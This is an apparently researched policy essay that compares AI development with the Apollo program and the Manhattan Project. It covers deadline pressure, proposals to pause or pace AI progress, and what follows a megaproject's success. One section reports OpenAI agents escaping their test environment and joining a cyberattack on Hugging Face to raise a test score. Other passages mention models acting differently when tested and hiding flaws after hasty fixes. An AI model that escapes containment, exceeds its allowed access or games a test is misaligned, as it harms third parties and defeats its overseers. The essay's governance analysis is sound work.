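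The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic was a risk because it could influence how its models behaved. Every firm that trains and updates its own models can do that, including those that signed the Pentagon's terms. If that ability alone is enough, the government could exclude almost any AI supplier it had a dispute with.

Neither side's contract terms are a good substitute for a law. The Pentagon's wording, "any lawful use", worries Anthropic because the law barely addresses autonomous weapons or the use of AI to search through Americans' data. If Congress prohibited the uses it considered unacceptable, that wording would exclude them too, and Anthropic would have much less to object to. The law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. At present, a restriction that one supplier insists on disappears when the Pentagon changes supplier.

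Officials still have not set out who may use a model for what, even after the government's other dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the export controls in June kept two leading models offline for 18 days. Officials have now shown that they can take a model away from the public and from the military.

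### A chief executive and a president

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order an American nuclear attack and whose aide follows him everywhere with the necessary equipment. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A nuclear attack could kill that many in half an hour, while the harm from a model would come later, when people used it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons.

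Gibbons finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limits on using them first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries the decision requires more than one person.

The comparison is in some ways unfair to the executives. Many employees test a model before its release, a board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a missile. But nobody can recall an open-weight model either, and executives, unlike a president, do not have to win an election. A president who gives the military custody of a bomb also keeps the decision to use it, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights leaves that decision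 to everyone who downloads them.

The usual defense of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is that he may have only minutes to respond to an attack. No company has to release an AI model that quickly. Requiring a second approval, from an independent board or a public agency, would delay the release somewhat and might lose the company some sales, but it would not leave the country unable to defend itself. The case for letting one person decide is therefore much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, even though a single release is very unlikely to do as much damage as a nuclear war.

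## What did deadlines and fear of rivals do to safety?

An AI company can usually delay a model's release, but its competitors give it reasons to hurry. NASA was also in a hurry in January 1967, because it had less than three years left to meet Kennedy's deadline and believed the Soviet Union might reach the Moon first.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy to rehearse the first crewed Apollo flight, which NASA hoped to launch on February 21. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA did not class the test as hazardous. But technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, about three times the pressure planned for space. In pure oxygen at that pressure, materials that barely smolder in air burn fiercely, and the cabin contained nylon netting,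 foam pads and a lot of Velcro.

At 6:31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire. About 15 seconds later the pressure burst the cabin wall. The inner hatch opened inward, so the expanding gas held it shut, and even in ideal conditions the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. Rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches. By then all three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

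NASA used pure oxygen because it was lighter and simpler to supply than a mixture of gases, and the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used it without a fire. The hatch opened inward so that it could not blow open in space. Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his Mercury capsule's hatch blew off after splashdown.

In late 1965, before the fire, General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo program, took a review team to North American Aviation, the contractor for the spacecraft and for one stage of the Saturn V. He told the company's president that he was not satisfied with its work on either. His team described late deliveries, rising costs and poor workmanship, but did not predict a fire. Its criticism pushed the contractor to work faster as well as better. Congress learned of the review only after the accident.

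Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, another Apollo contractor, gave a more direct warning in September 1966. He wrote to Joseph Shea, the spacecraft program manager, that NASA should not rely too heavily on the clean record of Mercury and Gemini. Shea answered in December that he thought the safety margin was large enough to keep a fire from starting.

### How far the schedule was to blame

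NASA's review board reported on the Apollo 1 fire in April 1967. It could not determine for certain what started the fire, but thought an electrical arc in the wiring was the most likely cause. It blamed the sealed oxygen cabin, the flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor arrangements for escape and rescue. The board wrote that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

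The Apollo 1 review board found that 113 significant engineering changes were unfinished when North American delivered the spacecraft, and that engineers ordered 623 more afterward. The board did not list the schedule as a cause of the fire, but a program with more time would probably have completed more of this work before putting a crew inside. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule" and had ignored the problems they saw every day.

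A Senate committee put more weight on "overconfidence and complacency" after years of safe tests in pure oxygen. That explains the use of pure oxygen in the cabin better than the schedule does, because NASA had chosen the atmosphere years earlier. The deadline probably did its harm later, when changing the atmosphere would have meant months of redesign.

### The recovery

NASA grounded its astronauts for more than 20 months. Engineers gave the spacecraft a single hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced most of the flammable materials, protected the wiring, and filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. George Low, who replaced Shea, set up a board to control every change to the design. By his count, the board had considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341 by July 1969.

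Apollo 7 carried the next crew into orbit on October 11, 1968, and Apollo 11 landed with five months to spare. The delay set the program back less than it might have, because the lunar lander and the Saturn V were not ready in early 1967 either. NASA flew both without crews while it rebuilt the cabin.

NASA was also lucky that its rival paused crewed flights. In April 1967 the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes on his new Soyuz spacecraft failed, and the Soviet Union flew no more crews for 18 months. NASA therefore lost little by waiting, but the two sides had no agreement to stop, and NASA could not have known when it grounded its own crews that the Soviet Union would do the same.

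### Apollo 8

The pressure returned in the summer of 1968. The lander was late again, and the CIA reported that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. In August Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon that December without a lander, instead of testing one in Earth orbit.

The Saturn V had flown only twice, both times without a crew. On its second flight, that April, it had shaken violently, two of its engines had shut down early, and another had failed to restart. Without a lander, the crew would also have no backup engine, so they would die in lunar orbit if the spacecraft's main engine failed there. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the lander kept that crew alive.

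But the people who took this risk understood it. Engineers found the causes of the rocket's problems and tested their repairs on the ground, managers made the final decision only after Apollo 7 had flown well, and the astronauts accepted the danger. In January 1967, nobody had thought the rehearsal was dangerous. NASA was under deadline pressure both times, but the second time it knew more about what could go wrong.

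### The mistaken race with Germany

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had joined the project because they feared a German one. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and captured the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb and did not yet have a working reactor. Groves wanted more proof, which the mission found in Germany the following spring.

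The work did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos that December, is the only scientist known to have quit because Germany had no bomb. Oppenheimer told a hearing in 1954 that his laboratory had never "worked harder at the speedup" than after the German surrender. The project had begun for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Ord attributes its strict timetable to the need to finish before the war ended, which by then meant before Japan surrendered.

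Hurry affected safety at the Trinity test. Officials wanted a result before President Truman's talks with Stalin opened at Potsdam on July 17, 1945. The project's chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had recommended other dates, but Groves and Oppenheimer went ahead on July 16, after a night of thunderstorms. Fallout drifted over ranches and small towns whose residents had received no warning. The Army had soldiers ready to evacuate them but did not do so. Secrecy was partly responsible, since a warning would have revealed the test.

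Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, concludes from the Manhattan Project that a project that misjudges its rivals will take unnecessary risks. The paper's example is the small chance, as some physicists saw it, that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. The choice of test date is a clearer example of haste, because the project's physicists had studied the danger of ignition and calculated that it would not happen.

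Fear of Germany was reasonable in 1942, when the Allies knew little about its nuclear program, but much less so by the end of 1944. An AGI project would therefore need someone to keep checking whether it was still in a race. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an intelligence office separate from the teams that build the models, so that its staff would have no reason to exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

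China is a more visible rival than Germany was. Its companies publish models that anyone can test, and the best of these models was about three months behind the American frontier in early December 2026. Officials could still be wrong about China's unreleased models, or about whether its government is aiming for superintelligence. They could also underestimate a rival, as their predecessors underestimated the Soviet Union after the war.

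### Two weeks at OpenAI

AI's closest equivalent to the Apollo 1 fire happened in July 2026 and killed nobody. Thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack took OpenAI's officials by surprise (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

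OpenAI paused training on its latest models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI announced new security measures on August 18, and by September 11 it had released GPT-6 Astra. On September 20 an agent escaped again. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and said it would not resume training until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix.

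OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, about a fortieth as long as NASA's. The comparison is a little unfair, since engineers can change software much faster than a spacecraft. But the first set of repairs failed within five weeks, which suggests the pause was too short.

The industry's normal pace leaves little time for testing. Between June and November 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models "every couple of weeks" that would make misuse or loss of control significantly more harmful. He worried that safety work might not keep up.

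### The proposals to slow down

Carroll's comment appears beneath *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed by July 28. Signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not yet ask anyone to stop.

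Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports two objections to the staff's request, that China would not wait and that the companies could simply stop. The staff letter's answer to the second is that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop alone for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure, but not that it could stop for a year. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman was soon discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival labs.

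In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) said that the attack on Hugging Face and the faster progress since the summer had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research, but he did not want to halt training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

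The second essay proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could sell a much more capable new model but not use it to help develop later ones. The rule is meant to slow the feedback loop of automated research. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic is taking two smaller steps on its own. It will try a 14-day wait of the same kind, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

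In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
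| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working in the meantime. All these estimates are very uncertain, because they come from a model of how AI might speed up its own development that nobody has yet been able to check against events. But it makes sense that a wait after every model would cause a longer delay than a single late start, since it interrupts the feedback loop each time.

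A law would keep Anthropic from falling behind OpenAI, but it would not bind Chinese companies. If the longer wait delayed American companies by two months, they would lose most of a three-month lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but his second essay relies much more on domestic law.

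Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in front gains from a rule that keeps its competitors from catching up. The rule may still be a good one, but the company's interest in it is a reason for someone outside the industry to write it.

### What NASA could do that AI companies cannot

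NASA controlled every crewed American flight, so one decision stopped them all. But if OpenAI stops training, Anthropic and Google can continue. Agreeing to a joint pause may also be legally risky for the companies, and their investors expect them to keep going.

The Apollo failure was also much easier to see than failures in AI. Three men had died in a cabin that investigators could take apart and compare with an undamaged spacecraft. According to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, only after it had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An AI model may also behave well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to correct bad behavior can teach a model to hide it, a risk that did not arise with Apollo's new hatch.

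Some AI failures may be impossible to undo. A company can go back to an older model more easily than NASA could rebuild a spacecraft, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet. The Apollo fire killed three volunteers, and NASA could try again. An AI accident might harm people who had no part in the project, and there might be no second attempt.

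### Would a single state project stop sooner?

If a government merged the AI companies into a single project, no domestic competitor could pressure it to weaken its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. A single project could set one danger threshold for all its work. The paper proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, with higher-level approval needed for a longer stop. Resuming would require a supermajority of an expert board that Congress had given legal authority.

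This would improve on Apollo, where Paige's warning went to the manager responsible for the schedule and six of the eight review board members worked for NASA. But a merged project would still have a foreign rival. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of being overtaken might lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when its tests were inconclusive. According to Axios, Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

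A state deadline can also be harder to postpone than a commercial one. A company that releases a model two months late may lose customers, but few people will remember the original date. Kennedy had announced his deadline to Congress and the world. NASA had enough time to recover from the fire, but by the summer of 1968 so little time remained that managers sent Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lander. The Potsdam meeting left even less time, and Groves tested the bomb in doubtful weather.

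A government with its own AGI project might also become less willing to hold back anyone's models. Fortune (2026) reported that officials held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Those officials had no deadline of their own to meet. If the models had belonged to a national project, holding them back would have meant delaying a program the officials had promised to finish.

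NASA's record is good evidence that a state project can stop for a long time after people have died, but much weaker evidence that one would stop before an accident. Stopping beforehand matters more if the first serious AI accident could be irreversible. Anthropic did briefly delay a training run before anything had gone wrong. A government that wanted its project to be able to do the same could announce the safety tests a system must pass, without promising a date.

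## What happens to a megaproject after it reaches its goal?

NASA landed people on the Moon five months before Kennedy's deadline, but its budget had already been falling for three years and kept falling. The bomb project also shrank after it succeeded, though it later grew far beyond its wartime size. Each program's later size depended largely on whether the government still had a use for what it made.

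### NASA's decline in numbers

The budgets in this table come from Gawdiak and Fedor's *NASA Historical Data Book* (1994). Most of the shares come from Logsdon's *Lessons from the Past* (2014). Logsdon prefers to compare NASA with other civilian programs whose funding Congress votes on each year, since those are its real competitors. The 2% figure comes from the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

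| Period | NASA's budget | Share of all federal spending | Share of civilian spending that Congress votes each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 1966 | over $5 billion | 4.4% | 19% |
| 1969 | almost $4 billion | about 2% | just over 8% |
| 1973–1974 | just over $3 billion | about 1% | about 6% |

Between 1966 and 1969 NASA's funding fell by less than a quarter, but its share of civilian spending fell by more than half because other programs were growing quickly. NASA's share of all federal spending has barely exceeded 1% since Apollo ended, according to The Space Report's *Space Data Insights*. In 2025 it was about 0.35%, by The Planetary Society's figures.

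Apollo accounted for just over half of the $49.4 billion NASA spent from 1960 to 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* People often confuse the two budgets. In 1966 Apollo cost about $3.0 billion. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total for that year as only $4.5 billion, but that figure probably leaves out administration and construction.

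In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA told Congress that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no money for fiscal 1974. The budget for the rest of the agency rose from roughly $2 billion in 1966 to $3 billion in 1974, roughly in line with prices, which rose by about half. The comparison is rough because some of the $2 billion was overhead for Apollo, but it suggests that most of the decline in NASA's budget came from the end of Apollo.

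The workforce shrank faster than the budget. NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people in 1965 and about 124,000 in 1977. NASA's own staff fell by about a third between 1969 and 1978, so most of the lost jobs were at contractors.

Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* describes how the workforce at Kennedy Space Center in Florida shrank from a peak of 26,000 in 1968. In April 1969 the center's director, Kurt Debus, warned local leaders to expect 18,500 by the middle of 1970, but the number fell to 16,235. The center lost only 40 of its 2,920 civil servants that fiscal year. NASA had given much of the work to contractors partly so that it wouldn't have too many permanent staff when Apollo ended. The space program had provided more than 40% of the county's jobs, yet unemployment never exceeded 6.5%, and contractors found work elsewhere for many of their employees.

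NASA had planned landings through Apollo 20. It canceled that mission in January 1970 because it needed the rocket to launch Skylab, a small space station. In September it canceled two more missions because of budget cuts. In 1971 Nixon considered canceling Apollo 16 and 17. The Space Review reports that he feared the effect of an accident in an election year. Alan Shepard, who commanded Apollo 14, compared the astronauts to the Wright brothers being told they could not have a second plane "because there's no need for airplanes".

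According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the agency's administrator, James Webb, shut down the Saturn V rocket's assembly line in 1968, when Lyndon Johnson was still president. Logsdon instead blames Nixon's decisions for ending production. The unused rockets became museum exhibits.

### Why support ran out

NASA's first budget cuts were partly normal, because a space program costs most while engineers are developing the hardware. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) links the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development to operations. NASA could have kept its budget up by starting another large project, but at the beginning of 1969 it had approval for only two crewed programs, Apollo and Skylab, and both would end by about 1975.

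Johnson protected Apollo but put off deciding what would follow it, whereas Nixon deliberately gave space a low priority. According to NASA's history of its Apollo engineers, Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him in 1965 to contain the space budget because the Vietnam War and his social programs were raising fears of inflation. Logsdon calculates that NASA's budget share fell more under Johnson than under any later president.

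On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led marchers and several mules to Cape Canaveral. He asked the government to spend its space money on food, clothing, housing and medical care for the poor. Thomas Paine, Webb's successor at NASA, answered that he would cancel the launch if that could solve poverty.

Many Americans shared Abernathy's doubts about the cost. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s most people thought Apollo was not worth the money, except in one poll at the time of the first landing, when 53% thought it was. In a 1967 poll cited by HuffPost, 46% opposed the Moon landing project and 43% supported it. By 1970, 56% thought the landing had not been worth the cost, according to Pew Research Center. But a year later 81% agreed that nothing could equal watching astronauts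 walk on the Moon live on television. Launius cautions that answers about space funding depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

Congress had paid for Apollo for years despite similarly low public support, so the polls can't fully explain why the program ended. In 1961, Kennedy went ahead despite majority opposition to the spending because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Once American astronauts had done that, Nixon saw little to gain from overriding public opinion. In December 1969, after two landings, he said he "did not see the need to go to the moon six more times".

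Apollo's clear goal had helped its managers greatly, but it became a disadvantage once the program achieved it. Each later mission brought back more science, but the race to the Moon was already won. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V, complained that some of his colleagues were waiting for another president like Kennedy to "offer us another planet".

### From Mars to the shuttle

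NASA had a plan to go to Mars after Apollo. In February 1969, Nixon asked the Space Task Group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew, to recommend what should follow the Moon program. *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), the group's report, reached him in September and described the Moon landing as "only a beginning". NASA had already given the group dates for a Mars flight, which would leave on November 12, 1981, and arrive the following August.

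The most ambitious of the report's three options would have more than doubled NASA's budget by 1980. It included a Mars landing in the 1980s, a lunar base, a station orbiting the Moon and a 50-person station orbiting Earth. The second option kept spending level for a few years and delayed the Mars flight until about 1986. The third was much the same but set no date for Mars. Agnew and Paine both recommended the second.

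Nixon chose none of them. In March 1970 he announced that the space program would have to compete for money like any other government activity, and that the country should stop treating it as a series of leaps on "a crash timetable".

The space shuttle, a reusable spacecraft for carrying people and cargo into orbit, was the only large piece of the plan to survive. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, had argued in October 1970 that a shuttle would keep astronauts flying without committing the country to a major new goal. That suited Nixon, who approved a cheaper version in January 1972. A panel of science advisers had warned that a program this large and risky would need a long-term national commitment like Apollo's, and that none was in sight.

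The shuttle first flew in 1981. NASA's original reason for building it was to supply a space station, but the station was not approved until 1984, and its first part did not reach orbit until 1998. NASA therefore flew the shuttle for 17 years without the station.

The old facilities also cost money. Administration's share of NASA's appropriations rose from 11% in the agency's first decade to 21% in its second, while annual research and development funding fell from almost $3.4 billion in 1969 to $2.2 billion in 1974. As late as 2012, a review that Logsdon quotes found that NASA's budget was under stress partly because of "a large, aging infrastructure" from the Apollo years.

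In the 1970s, NASA still landed the robotic Viking probes on Mars, sent Voyager to Jupiter, and launched satellites that monitored crops and pollution. Logsdon also concedes that Nixon may have judged the public's wishes correctly. In his view, the problem was that NASA kept its ambitions after losing the money for them.

### The bomb project's slump

The bomb project's decline was shorter and had a different cause. Wellerstein attributes it to wartime haste and secrecy, which left officials little time to plan for peace. The expensive wartime plants deteriorated, and the program languished until the late 1940s. Congress didn't decide who should run it until August 1946. Meanwhile, scientists returned to their universities, DuPont left Hanford, and most of Y-12's separation units shut down permanently.

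But the government still wanted bombs. Each new one added to the arsenal, whereas another Moon landing mostly repeated something NASA had already done. The Soviet Union also soon became a nuclear rival, but it had lost the race to the Moon. In a 2012 essay, Wellerstein notes that the government eventually expanded the wartime complex to several times the size anyone would have guessed. A program can therefore recover from a slump if its customer still wants the product, although it may have to replace lost people and equipment.

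### What would keep AI going?

A sudden loss of purpose like Apollo's looks much less likely for AI. AI companies have many customers who pay for their models every month, whether or not anyone thinks AGI has arrived. NASA was the only customer for Moon landings, and the 81% who loved watching them on television did not pay to watch. People also don't agree on what would count as AGI, so there may never be a day when everyone decides the job is done.

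Customers may sustain the use of AI more easily than its growth. The largest data center builders, hoping for much higher revenue later, have been spending so much that they may need to borrow. If that hope faded, they would probably stop building new sites first. They would have less reason to close existing ones, because they would already have paid for the chips. Electricity is a small part of a data center's yearly cost, so an owner whose revenue covers power, staff and repairs loses less by staying open than by closing.

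The AI equivalent of NASA's decline would be a pause in training larger models, while people kept using the ones they had. Millions of users would hardly notice at first. But the researchers who know how to train new models might leave, and a company or government that wanted to resume training would have to rebuild its teams.

### If a government declares victory

A state-run AGI project would be more likely to be cut back after reaching its goal, as Apollo was, especially if its leaders had promised to reach a symbolic milestone before China. If they announced success when a model passed a chosen test, Congress could reasonably ask why it should keep paying, and the project might have no customers outside the government to replace the lost funding.

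After an AGI project reached its goal, someone would still have to guard the model's weights, monitor its behavior in use, and fix faults that testing had missed. NASA could put a spare Saturn V in a museum without endangering anyone, but a powerful model would still be worth stealing and could still do harm. Rivals might match it within months, which would reduce the value of stealing it but not the danger of misuse.

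When Kennedy Space Center cut jobs, contractors' employees went first because NASA had arranged the work so that it could shed them easily. To avoid losing an AGI project's security and safety staff in the same way, a government could put them on the permanent payroll, with funding that didn't depend on the next milestone, and use contractors to build the data centers.

The United States might not keep its lead in AGI long enough for the project to disappear. If China soon released an equal or better model, Congress would probably restore the project's funding, much as the bomb program recovered after its slump. But nobody else had a bomb in 1947, so the United States could tolerate a few slow years. A break in AI safety work would be more dangerous if several competitors were close behind and the project had to hire new people quickly.

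### If investors stop paying

A collapse in private funding could leave data centers unused before anyone claims to have built AGI. AI depends on financial markets, as Tooze points out, and lenders can withdraw much faster than Congress usually ends a program. Unfinished sites would stand empty, and creditors would sell some of the finished ones at low prices. Buyers would have to use the chips soon, before they became outdated. A government that wanted its own AGI project could buy computing power cheaply, though voters might not like spending public money on an industry that had just collapsed.

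Revenue would pay for the upkeep of any data center that still had enough customers. Security and safety work would be harder to protect, because customers rarely pay for it directly and a company close to bankruptcy needs to save money quickly. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could fund this work from their other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable income. If one of them failed, its model weights would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might not be the most careful one.

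The government would probably pay for some of this work, as it still pays to clean up the waste at Hanford. It could reduce the bill by making AI companies set money aside while they can still raise it easily from investors. American regulators already require the owners of nuclear power plants to save for dismantling them. An AI fund could pay a small team to guard a failed company's weights and monitor any models still in use until a suitable buyer took over. If none appeared, the team could delete the weights at almost no cost, provided nobody outside the company had a copy.
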